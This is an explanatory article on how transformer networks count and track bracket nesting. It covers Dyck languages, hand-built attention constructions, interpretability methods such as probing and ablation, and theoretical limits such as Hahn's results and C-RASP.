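# How transformers represent nesting depth, counters and stacks

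## What has to be stored when text nests or repeats

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single symbols, and at every position it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Many of these predictions depend only on the last few tokens, but others require a tally of everything since some earlier point. For example, a closing brace in a program has to match an opening brace that may be hundreds of lines earlier, and in text wrapped to a fixed width, the position of the next line break depends on how many characters are already on the line.

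Researchers often study how a network keeps such a tally by training small transformers on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. The rule determines the correct tally at every token, so researchers can compare it with the network's internal state. Much of this work uses strings made only of brackets.

The string `([]())` has two types of bracket. Someone checking it from left to right can put each opening bracket on top of a stack and remove the top one when the matching closing bracket appears.

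| Token | Pile, bottom to top | Depth | Top of stack | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | `(` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `[` | `(` `[` | 2 | `[` | `(` `[` `]` |
| `]` | `(` | 1 | `(` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `(` | `(` `(` | 2 | `(` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `)` | `(` | 1 | `(` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `)` | empty | 0 | none | `(` `[` or end of string |

The pile is a stack, a memory that allows additions and removals only at the top. Depth is the number of brackets still open after a token, which equals the opening brackets so far minus the closing brackets so far. The top of the stack is the most recent unclosed bracket. The depth is 2 after both the second and fourth tokens, but the legal closing bracket differs because the top of the stack differs. As Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, at most one closing bracket is legal at any point.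 The top of the stack determines which one, and depth affects what can come next only through whether it is zero.

### Counters and stacks

With a single type of bracket, every entry in the pile is the same, so only the pile's height matters. One counter can store that height. A counter is a whole number that a machine can raise, lower and compare with zero. To recognize Dyck-1, the language of correctly nested strings with one bracket type, the machine adds 1 for `(` and subtracts 1 for `)`. The string belongs to the language if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. The count also determines the legal next tokens. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) train models to output the full set of legal next tokens given the start of a string. They count a model as recognizing the language if it gets this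 set right at every position.

Shuffle-k is the language of strings made by interleaving k independent Dyck-1 strings, each with its own bracket type. Each type has to balance, but the types may cross, so `([)]` belongs to Shuffle-2. A checker for Shuffle-2 needs two counters, one for round brackets and one for square brackets. On `([)]`, the counts are (1,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (0,0) after each successive bracket. The checker doesn't need a stack, and several closing brackets may be legal at once.

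Dyck-k is the language of correctly nested strings with k types of bracket, so it excludes `([)]`. Counters of this kind no longer suffice when k is 2 or more, because the order of the open brackets matters as well as their number. Ten open brackets of two types can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different stacks, whereas two counters that sum to ten can take only 11 pairs of values. With twenty types, ten open brackets can form about ten trillion stacks, so storing one takes about 43 bits, compared with 20 bits for a counter that runs to a million.

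Many experiments limit nesting depth. Dyck-(k, D) is the part of Dyck-k in which depth never exceeds D, so the number of possible stacks is finite, and at depth D no further opening bracket is legal. Even a small D allows most of the nesting found in natural language. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, cite linguistic work which found that clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

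A 1959 theorem by Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger shows that every context-free language (the class that covers the nested phrases of a grammar or the nested blocks of most programming languages) can be built from a Dyck language in two steps. The first step keeps only the bracket strings that pass a filter with finite memory, and the second replaces each bracket with a fixed piece of text. All the unbounded nesting in the resulting language therefore comes from the brackets. For example, the language of n a's followed by n b's comes from taking the Dyck-1 strings in which all openers precede all closers, then replacing `(` with `a` and `)` with `b`. *Chomsky-Schützenberger Representation Theorem* (Roos, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof.

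### What a transformer has to work with

At each token position a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token, usually with a code for its position added. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers whose dimensions act as memory, because what one layer adds stays until another removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but the number is fixed for each model.

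Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Position i computes a query vector $q_i$, every position j computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and the output at i is

$$c_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}\right).$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. The limit j ≤ i keeps a language model from using tokens it has yet to predict. A layer usually has several of these units, called attention heads, side by side. Attention is followed by a feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each position separately. It applies a linear map, then a function that sets negative numbers to zero (or a smoother version of that function), then a second linear map.

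Layer normalization keeps a vector's entries in a workable range. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift.

None of this suits a number that can grow without limit. A program that checks brackets updates its counter once per token, and each update depends on the previous one. In a transformer, a layer at position i can receive only what lower layers wrote at position i − 1, so a counter passed from token to token would advance by one token per layer, and a twelve-layer network would run out of layers after about a dozen brackets. Bhattamishra and colleagues likewise observe that transformers start their computation from scratch at each step and cannot directly maintain a counter.

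The network can instead use attention to tally the whole prefix at once, but attention returns an average, not a sum. If openers carry the value +1 and closers −1, equal attention to i tokens gives the depth divided by i. A depth of 2 becomes 0.2 after ten tokens and 0.002 after a thousand. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer algorithms, explains why designers accept such fractions. Under common assumptions, every value inside a transformer stays within a fixed bound regardless of input length, so a raw count is hard to produce.

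Layer normalization can also erase depth. If a two-dimensional vector holds depth 1 as (1, −1) and depth 5 as (5, −5), normalization turns both into (1, −1). The depth survives if the network stores a constant beside it. For example, (5, −5, 1, −1) becomes roughly (1.39, −1.39, 0.28, −0.28), which preserves the 5 to 1 ratio of depth to constant.

Finally, computers store each number with finite precision, so a vector with a fixed number of dimensions can take only finitely many states. Yao and colleagues point out that telling n positions apart takes a number of bits that grows with log n. They found that precision caused no trouble in practice for inputs under ten thousand tokens. Theorists have derived formal limits from these obstacles, but a trained model has to deal with some version of them at any length.

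### Four candidate answers

Researchers have proposed four accounts of where a trained transformer stores nesting depth or the stack. Some of these accounts are compatible, since a model could store depth in one form and the types of the open brackets in another.

In a direction code, the model stores a quantity as the size of the activation along one fixed vector. With the vector v = (0.6, 0.8), depth 1 is stored as (0.6, 0.8), depth 2 as (1.2, 1.6) and depth 5 as (3, 4). The dot product of each stored vector with v equals the depth.

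A manifold code stores the quantity as a position on a curve or surface that bends through several dimensions. For example, each extra level of depth could rotate a vector of length 1 by 15 degrees. Depth 0 is then (1, 0), depth 2 is (0.87, 0.50), depth 6 is (0, 1), and depth 12 is (−1, 0). The angle encodes the depth, and the length stays the same. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) argue for curves because a separate dimension for every value of a count wastes space, while a single dimension is not expressive enough.

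A distributed code stores the state across a subspace of many dimensions rather than in a single direction. For example, a stack of two brackets can be stored as the vector ±a ± b, where a = (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). The sign of a is plus if the lower bracket is round and minus if it is square, and the sign of b gives the upper bracket in the same way.

| Stack, bottom to top | Code |
|---|---|
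| `(` `(` | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| `(` `[` | (0, 2, 0, 2) |
| `[` `(` | (0, −2, 0, −2) |
| `[` `[` | (−2, 0, −2, 0) |

Direction a encodes the lower bracket and direction b the upper one, and both are needed to recover the stack. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a larger code of this kind in a bracket-matching transformer.

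In the last account, the model doesn't store a stack. When it needs the top of the stack, an attention head finds the matching opener among the earlier tokens and copies its type, so the text itself serves as the memory. The head still needs a way to identify the right opener, and nesting depth is an obvious candidate.

### How investigators look inside

A linear probe is a linear map trained to predict a known quantity, such as depth, from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. To check the probe, Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trains a second one on scrambled depth labels and reports how much better the original probe performs.

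Ablation means removing a component, a direction or a subspace to see how the model's behaviour changes. Removing a direction w of length 1 from an activation h gives h − (w · h)w. In the direction code above, removing v from (3, 4) leaves (0, 0), which erases the stored depth of 5. Careful researchers also remove random directions for comparison, because any damage to a network may lower its accuracy.

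Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. For example, a researcher can run a model on `((` and on `([`, then copy the activation at one layer and position from the second run into the first. If the model then predicts `]` after `((`, the copied activation contained information that distinguishes the two strings, and that information affected the output.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, with a penalty for using many directions at once. Researchers don't have to choose a quantity to look for in advance, but they have to work out afterwards what each direction responds to. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that models store concepts as directions (Lee, Canby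 and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

Probes take the least work of these tools and are the easiest to read too much into. A linear probe can fit well even when the representation is curved. For example, a linear map from the thirteen points on the half-circle above to depth accounts for 98 percent of the variance (R² = 0.98). Gurnee and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. A linear probe for the number of characters in the current line reached an R² of 0.985, although the count follows a twisting curve in about six dimensions.

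A probe can also find information that the model never uses. What a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless something removes it, even if no later layer reads it, and a probe may be able to read a quantity only because it correlates with one the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents this in image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions that cover the objects, but patching those positions no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching did flip the answer even though probes recovered little there, so a failed probe is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use a quantity.

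Two experiments that removed depth information from bracket models had opposite results. Singh trained one-layer transformers on Shuffle-k and removed a single direction that a depth probe had found, and the share of fully correct strings fell to nearly zero. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on Dyck-(k, D) with twenty or more bracket types. Depth was readable there too, but removing it from the residual stream hardly affected accuracy on distant bracket pairs, while blocking attention to the matching opener destroyed it. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In Shuffle-k the legal closing brackets depend on which counters are above zero, whereas in Dyck-k the legal closer depends on the top of the stack. Singh also removed the direction after the transformer's last layer and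 did not rerun the network, so his result is about what the final readout uses, not how the model computed the depth.

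## How attention layers can count and match brackets

Theorists have hand-designed transformer weights that count and match brackets. These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, though training may find different ones. Researchers can also use them to calculate where each way of storing depth fails.

### Counting by averaging

The simplest construction is the equal-attention average, which turns +1 for each opener and −1 for each closer into depth divided by position. A head computes it when its query and key matrices are zero, because every attention score is then equal. For `((()))` the head outputs the following:

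| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `(` | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Head output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

At position 5, depth 1 reads 0.2. At position 1,001 of a longer string, the same depth reads about 0.001. The sign of the output is correct at any length, but telling a small depth from zero gets harder. A feed-forward layer computes a continuous function, so its output can't jump from 0 to 1 the moment its input leaves zero. What it can compute is a ramp,

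$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

where ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The ramp rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ε. With ε = 0.2 it correctly outputs 1 for depth 1 at position 5, but at position 1,001 it outputs only 0.005. A test that works up to length n needs an ε of 1/n or less, so its weights and its numerical precision have to grow with n.

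Recognizing Dyck-1 takes a test of the final depth and a test of every prefix. Yang and colleagues do both in two layers, without layer normalization, adapting a construction by Bhattamishra and colleagues. The first attention layer computes the running balance divided by position. Its feed-forward layer then flips the sign and applies ReLU, which gives an error signal that is positive only where the balance is negative. The second attention layer averages these errors over the whole prefix. On the invalid string `())(` the network computes:

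| Token | Balance | Balance ÷ position | Error | Average error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `)` | −1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| `(` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

The string ends with a balance of zero, but the average error is above zero, so the string is not in Dyck-1.

Averaging twice makes the precision problem worse. A single violation late in a string of n tokens produces an error of about 1/n, and the second average divides it by n again. The tolerance therefore has to be 1/n², or one millionth for a thousand tokens. A fixed set of weights can still produce the two numbers at the end of a string of any length, but then something outside the network has to compare them with zero. For the network itself to output yes or no, its designer has to choose a maximum length in advance.

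The algorithm is short, which may help explain why transformers learn it easily. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2026) expresses it as seven operations in C-RASP, a small programming language of counting operations. The paper then uses the program's size to bound the number of training examples needed by an idealized learner that draws random weights until some fit the data.

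### Cancelling brackets from the inside out

With several bracket types, a count is not enough to check that brackets match. If nesting depth is limited, a network can instead cross off matching pairs, starting with the innermost.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with Dyck-1 at a maximum depth of 2. Each token carries +1 or −1, its position as a fraction i/n of the string length, and a bit that marks it as still active. The construction uses hard attention, an idealization in which a head puts all its weight on the token with the highest score. In the first layer, one head attends to the token immediately to the left and another to the token immediately to the right. The feed-forward layer then pairs each opener with a closer that directly follows it and switches off both active bits. The second layer does the same with the nearest tokens that are still active. The string is valid if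 no active token remains.

On `(()())`, the first layer cancels positions 2 and 3 and positions 4 and 5. The second layer cancels positions 1 and 6, so the network accepts the string. On `((()))`, which has depth 3, the two layers cancel the two inner pairs and leave the outer brackets active, so the network rejects it.

In the version by Yao and colleagues, the left-looking head finds the nearest active token by scoring each position j as j/n, minus 1 if that token is already matched. For the last bracket of `(()())` in the second layer, positions 1 to 5 score 0.17, −0.67, −0.50, −0.33 and −0.17. Position 1 has the highest score, although it is the farthest away, because the other four are already matched.

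The depth-2 example comes from a more general construction by Yao and colleagues, which recognizes Dyck-(k, D) by repeating the matching step in D layers and comparing bracket types. Each token stores its type in binary, along with a bit for open or closed, the position i/n, a match bit and an error bit. With twenty bracket types, each token needs nine numbers. When attention pairs an opener with a closer, the feed-forward layer compares their types and sets the match bit if they agree or the error bit if they don't. In one last layer, the final token attends to any bracket that has an error or no match. The recognizer has D + 1 layers, and its width grows with log k but not with D.

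This network never stores depth in any form. Depth can't be read from the order in which pairs cancel either, because that order depends on how many levels lie inside each pair. In `(()())`, for example, the outer pair has the smallest depth and cancels last.

The method needs another layer for each level of nesting, and one of the three heads in each matching layer attends to later tokens, which a language model's attention does not allow. Yao and colleagues adapt the method to generation, in D layers, by appending a special token to the prefix and reading the prediction there. The heads can then attend to later tokens within the prefix, though standard language models do not work this way.

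### Finding the open bracket by its depth

The other construction by Yao and colleagues attends only backwards and needs two layers, whatever the value of D. It generates Dyck-(k, D), meaning that it gives every legal next token a probability above some fixed threshold and every illegal one a probability below it.

Matching brackets this way relies on the fact that the top of the stack is the most recent opener whose depth equals the current depth. If that opener had been closed, the depth would have dropped below its level, and only a later opener could have raised it back. After `([]()`, for example, the depth is 1. The opener at position 1 has depth 1, and those at positions 2 and 4 have depth 2, so the top of the stack is the round bracket at position 1.

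The first layer computes depth by averaging, but the result d/i is no good for matching, since equal depths at different positions give different numbers. The network also needs 1/i, which it can get from another head or from the positional encoding. A linear map then produces the pair

$$\left(\frac{d}{i},\; \frac{D+2-d}{i}\right)$$

together with the negatives of both entries. The four numbers have a mean of zero, so layer normalization only rescales them, and the common factor 1/i drops out. What remains is a direction with angle

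$$\theta(d) = \arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}.$$

For D = 3, depths 0 to 3 lie at 0, 14.0, 33.7 and 56.3 degrees, wherever in the string they occur.

In the second layer, a head at position i scores each earlier position j as

$$20D^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) + 2o_j + \frac{j}{n},$$

where **d** is the unit vector at the depth's angle and o is 1 for openers and 0 for closers. Two equal depths have a dot product of 1. Two different depths have one below 1 − 1/(10D²), so a wrong depth lowers the score by more than 2. The middle term favours openers, and the last term favours the most recent of those that remain. The head copies the type of the opener it finds, and the feed-forward layer permits the matching closer, plus any opener if the depth is below D. A start token acts as an opener at depth 0. When the head lands on it, the string may end.

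Yao and colleagues state the result for softmax attention, but they describe the second head as using hard attention. Softmax can only approximate hard attention, and the last term of the score makes this difficult. In a string like `()()()(`, all the openers have depth 1, and neighbouring ones differ in score by 2/n, which is 0.002 for a thousand tokens. Under a rule from Yang and colleagues, softmax needs a gap of about 9 at this length to return a bit that rounds correctly, so the scores would have to be about 4,500 times larger.

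The generator's width also grows only with log k. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps only its current state, so it has to store the whole stack in that state, which takes memory proportional to D log k for the same language. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens instead, but it needs numerical precision that grows with log n.

The same design can handle unlimited depth if the string length n replaces D in the angle. The network then needs n as an input, and the dot products for different depths can differ by as little as about 1/n². Yao and colleagues doubt that a network would learn this version through training.

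They also trained transformers on bounded nesting. With eight bracket types, a maximum depth of 10 and strings of up to 700 tokens, models with two or more layers chose closing brackets almost perfectly at the training lengths. On strings of 701 to 1,400 tokens, models that received position i as the single number i/6000 remained nearly perfect, but models with learned position vectors or the standard sine and cosine encoding did not. Two-layer models with the single-number encoding stayed above 94 percent accuracy on longer strings in every language tested, with up to 128 bracket types and depths of up to 15. These scores would be expected if the models had learned something like the generator, but accuracy alone can't establish that they did.

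### The layer-norm hash

The generator's angle depends on a maximum depth fixed in advance. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use a more general code, the layer-norm hash, which works for any count. They define it as

$$\phi(x, y) = \mathrm{layernorm}(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y),$$

with a layer normalization that scales the vector to length 1. Suppose one head has computed a count c as c/i. Another head can supply 1/i by averaging a value of 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. Since normalization removes any common factor,

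$$\phi(c/i,\, 1/i) = \phi(c,\, 1),$$

and the position disappears. A count of 2 arrives as (0.2, 0.1) at position 10 and as (0.002, 0.001) at position 1,000, and in both cases the hash is (0.63, 0.32, −0.63, −0.32).

The dot product of two hashes is 1 if the counts are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so a head can find earlier positions with the same count. Merrill and Sabharwal use this to simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, with a transformer that writes intermediate tokens before it answers. Each token records one change to the machine's tape, and the hash lets attention find the last change to the current cell.

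The negative entries only keep the mean at zero. Without them, the hash is the pair (c, 1) scaled to length 1, which is a point on a circular arc. Its angle from the point for c = 0 is arctan(c).

| Count | Angle | Distance to the next count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 45° |
| 3 | 71.6° | 4.4° |
| 10 | 84.3° | 0.5° |
| 100 | 89.4° | 0.006° |

The hashes of all the whole numbers lie on a quarter circle, and the step from 0 to 1 takes up half of it. Neighbouring counts are roughly 1/c² radians apart. The difference is even smaller for an attention head that compares hashes by dot product, because the dot product of two nearby unit vectors falls short of 1 by only about half the square of the angle between them. For counts of 3 and 4 the shortfall is 0.003. For 100 and 101 it is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is less than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. The mathematical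 guarantee holds for every count, but using it requires precision that grows with the length of the input, which Merrill and Sabharwal assume.

Knowing the maximum depth D in advance makes it much easier to tell large depths apart. With D = 100, the angle used by Yao and colleagues puts depths 99 and 100 about 0.59 degrees apart, around a hundred times as far apart as the hash does.

The hash also needs a small change to the architecture. A standard transformer normalizes the whole residual stream, so all of its entries affect the scale. Merrill and Sabharwal let each layer apply a linear map before normalizing, which can select the few entries to normalize.

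Yang and colleagues compare the hash with other codes that let a head look up a number:

- A one-hot code gives each number its own dimension. The correct match always scores 1 and every other number scores 0, but a million values take a million dimensions.
- Nearly perpendicular random vectors also keep a fixed gap between right and wrong matches, and the width grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. The constants are large, though. With a tolerance of 1/4, their formula asks for about 1,460 dimensions for a thousand values, which is worse than one-hot, and about 2,800 for a million.
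- A quadratic code uses the query (q, 1) and the key (2j, −j²). The score 2qj − j² is highest at j = q and at least 1 lower at any other whole number. The keys lie on a parabola, which keeps them apart in only two dimensions, but their entries grow with the square of the largest number.

### What a longer range costs

These codes can be used to look up an equal count or to read the count out as a number. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) calculate how large a network's weights must be to read out the number. They study a single attention head that counts the spaces in a text. A linear map reads the answer from a special token at the end, and its output only has to be correct after rounding.

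Without layer normalization, softmax places the counts on a straight segment. In a text made only of spaces, count n lies a fraction n/(n + γ) of the way along, where γ is the attention weight on the end token relative to one space. With γ = 1, the counts from 0 to 4 lie at 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80, so the steps shrink and no linear map can make them equal. A large enough γ keeps all the counts near the start of the segment, where the steps are almost equal. Setting γ = 20,000 is enough to count to 100. Count 100 then lies at 0.004975, and multiplying by 20,000 gives 99.5, just enough to round to 100.

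Layer normalization after attention turns the segment into an arc, with count n at the angle arctan(ωn). The weights set ω, and ω = 1 gives the angles of the layer-norm hash. The steps between counts again shrink as n grows, and the solution is still to keep the counts near the start, but an arc departs from a straight line more slowly. With ω = 0.001, count 100 lies at 5.7 degrees, and the linear map has to multiply by only 1,000 to give 99.5.

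How far this allows smaller weights depends on which trained vectors contribute to the magnification. Shaffy and colleagues measure this by the smallest limit on the length of every trained vector that still allows correct counting up to L. At a fixed width, this limit grows in proportion to L without normalization. If normalization follows attention and has no learned scale, the limit grows as L^(3/2), because the final linear map has to supply all the magnification. A learned scale supplies some of it, so the limit grows as L^(3/4), the slowest growth among the softmax designs they study. Most current models normalize before attention. In that arrangement, the limit grows in proportion to L if the scale is learned. Without a learned scale, no weights in their basic setup can count correctly beyond some maximum L.

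The steps shrink because of the division in softmax. If the head adds up its weighted values without dividing, every space moves the output by the same amount, and the head can count exactly at any length with weights of a fixed size. A classifier with a separate output for each count also works with weights of a fixed size, since the counts only have to stay in order. However, it has to store one vector per count, and the margin between the right answer and the next best shrinks as the maximum count grows. In trained classifiers, the smallest margin, adjusted for overall scale, fell from about 10⁻³ at a maximum count of 100 to 10⁻⁶ at 1,000.

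The trained models also had the predicted geometry. A model trained to output the count as a number packed 1,001 counts into about 0.01 degrees of arc, while one trained as a classifier spread them over nearly 100 degrees. The same architecture on the same task can therefore produce a code that looks straight or visibly curved, depending on how the answer is read out. The models had one layer and one head, and the growth rate predicted for a learned scale was not clearly visible in training.

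The table below sets out the constructions, with n for the length of the input.

| Construction | What it does | Geometry of the code | What limits its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, Yang and colleagues | Recognizes Dyck-1 in 2 layers | Scalar d/i on a line | Zero tests need tolerances of 1/n and 1/n² |
| Cancelling, Yao and colleagues | Recognizes Dyck-(k, D) in D + 1 layers | Match and error bits, no depth | One layer per level; scores 1/n apart |
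| Depth matching, Yao and colleagues | Generates Dyck-(k, D) in 2 layers | Angle on an arc scaled to D | D fixed in advance; openers at equal depth score as little as 2/n apart |
| Layer-norm hash, Merrill and Sabharwal | Finds equal counts | Angle arctan(c) on an arc | Neighbours about 1/c² radians apart |
| One-hot lookup, Yang and colleagues | Finds equal numbers | A separate axis for each value | One dimension per value |
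| Quadratic lookup, Yang and colleagues | Finds equal numbers | Parabola | Entries grow as n² |
| Softmax count without normalization, Shaffy and colleagues | Outputs a count up to L | Segment with shrinking steps | Weights grow in proportion to L |
| Softmax count, then normalization with a learned scale, Shaffy and colleagues | Outputs a count up to L | Arc with shrinking steps | Weights grow as L^(3/4) |

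## What theory rules out and what it predicts for longer inputs

The hand-built networks need larger weights, finer precision or more layers as bracket strings get longer or deeper. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a large class of transformers cannot avoid such increases.

### One token's influence shrinks with length

Hahn shows that an adversary can fix a small share of a hard-attention transformer's input so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining tokens, where c does not grow with the length of the input. A hard-attention head attends only to the highest-scoring token, so the adversary places tokens that score highest for many heads at once. Those heads then never attend to the remaining positions, whatever tokens are there. The adversary repeats this for every layer.

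Suppose a string of 1,000 brackets starts with 200 openers and ends with 200 closers, and the adversary fixes another 100 in between. The remaining 500 brackets can still make the string balanced or unbalanced. If the output depends on fewer than 500 of them, flipping one of the others in a balanced string changes the right answer but not the output. No hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads recognizes Dyck-1 at every length, though a given network may fail only on strings much longer than this one. The proof holds for any numerical precision and any weight size.

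Soft attention gives every token some weight. Hahn shows that if all attention scores lie between −A and A, no token in a string of n can receive more than e^(2A)/(n − 1) of the attention. With A = 1 and n = 1,000, that is 0.7 percent. Changing one token therefore changes the attention output at any other position by an amount at most proportional to 1/n. The feed-forward layers can magnify this change only by a fixed factor, and the number of layers is fixed, so the change in the final output is also at most proportional to 1/n.

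Suppose two long prefixes differ only in their first token, `(` or `[`, and continue with the same matched pairs. The bracket that closes the first token must be `)` in one case and `]` in the other, but the network's outputs for the two prefixes converge as the prefixes get longer, so it can't reliably predict the right bracket for both. For strings drawn from a simple random grammar, Hahn proves that the prediction loss on Dyck-2 stays a fixed amount above the best possible. On PARITY, the language of bit strings with an even number of 1s, predictions approach chance.

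The soft-attention result limits a network's confidence but not its accuracy. The averaging network for Dyck-1 gets the sign of the balance right at every length, even though the value it computes shrinks as the input grows. Hahn explains that proving equally strong limits on accuracy would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory. He also points out that for any maximum length, some transformer makes no mistakes on inputs up to that length, so the results need not matter at the lengths people use.

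Later constructions avoid the impossibility results by breaking an assumption of the proofs. The hard-attention argument fails when depth is limited, because D + 1 openers in a row already put a string outside Dyck-(k, D). The tokens the adversary chooses may then determine the answer, in which case a network that ignores the rest makes no mistake. This is why the cancelling network of Yao and colleagues can work. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) shows that its title holds when heads attend only backwards or only forwards. The star-free languages are those that can be described with union, complement and concatenation alone, and they include bounded-depth Dyck but not PARITY or unbounded Dyck-1.

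Hahn's bound for soft attention does not cover layer normalization, which is one way to avoid the limit. Layer normalization removes a common scale factor, so it can bring a difference that shrank with input length back to full size. In practice, software adds a small constant to the divisor, which limits the magnification.

Another solution is to let the attention scores grow with the input length n. If a network multiplies its scores by log n, a token that scored 2 while all others scored 0 gets a weight of n² against 1 for each of the others, so it keeps nearly all the attention at any length. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) studies this sharpening and includes a program for all of Dyck-k. The program gives each closer the same level as its matching opener, finds the nearest earlier bracket at that level and checks its type. In `([)]`, the third token is at level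 2, where the nearest earlier bracket is `[`, so the program reports an error.

Experiments on counter languages, which a machine with a few counters can recognize, were more encouraging than Hahn's theorems. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal built transformers by hand for a group of these languages that includes Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k. Trained transformers also did well on this group, and their internal values correlated strongly with those in the hand-built versions. The trained transformers were much less reliable than LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on regular languages, which a machine with finitely many states can recognize, so the need for an unbounded counter was evidently not what made a language hard for transformers.

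### A single layer needs width

A transformer with only one layer needs a width that grows almost in proportion to the input's length to recognize Dyck-(2, 2), even though this language limits nesting depth. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*.

In their proof, two people, Alice and Bob, know the network's weights and want to compute its output together. Alice sees the tokens at odd positions and Bob sees those at even positions. An attention head's output is a weighted average, so each person can sum the weighted values and the attention weights over their own tokens and send both sums to the other. For H heads of width m and p-bit numbers, they need to exchange at most 3m(p + log N)H bits on an input of N tokens.

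Checking the brackets takes far more communication than this if the network is narrow. An even number of tokens always lies between an opener and its closer, so Alice holds one bracket of every pair and Bob holds the other. In `()[]()`, Alice sees `([(` and Bob sees `)])`, and they have to compare the types pair by pair. With nesting up to depth 2, they must exchange at least N − 1 bits. Together the two results give

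$$mH \ge \frac{N-1}{3(p+\log N)}.$$

With 32-bit numbers, the right-hand side is about 8 for a thousand tokens and about 6,400 for a million. A constant-size recurrent network can do the task, and so can two-layer transformers that don't widen in proportion to the input.

In experiments, one-layer transformers of width 256 were nearly perfect up to length 100 but less accurate on longer strings, while two-layer transformers of width 64 were nearly perfect at length 400. The theorem does not explain this gap, because at length 400 it only requires mH to be above 3, and the one-layer models were more than wide enough to satisfy that bound.

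### A programming language for counting

Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024). A C-RASP program evaluates a list of definitions at every position in a string. Some definitions give a truth value by testing which symbol is at the position, comparing two numbers, or combining earlier truth values with "and" and "not". Others give a whole number by counting the positions so far at which an earlier definition is true, or by adding or subtracting earlier numbers. The program accepts the string if its last definition is true at the last token.

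The program for Dyck-1 has seven lines. The table shows it running on `())()(`, an invalid string that *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) uses as an example.

| Line | Definition | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L: number of `(` so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | R: number of `)` so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | V: is L < R? | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
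| 4 | E: number of positions so far where V holds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | M: is E = 0? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 6 | B: is L = R? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | D: M and B | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The full string has three brackets of each kind, so B is true, but the violation at the third token keeps D false from then on.

Equal attention divides both counts by the same position, so comparing the results gives the same answer as comparing the counts. Line 4 counts something that depends on counts, so the program has depth 2. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues explain that programs of depth k define the same languages as k-layer transformers with fixed precision. The transformer needs a width of only about twice the number of definitions.

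### From programs to longer inputs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that, under an idealized form of training, transformers generalize to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program.

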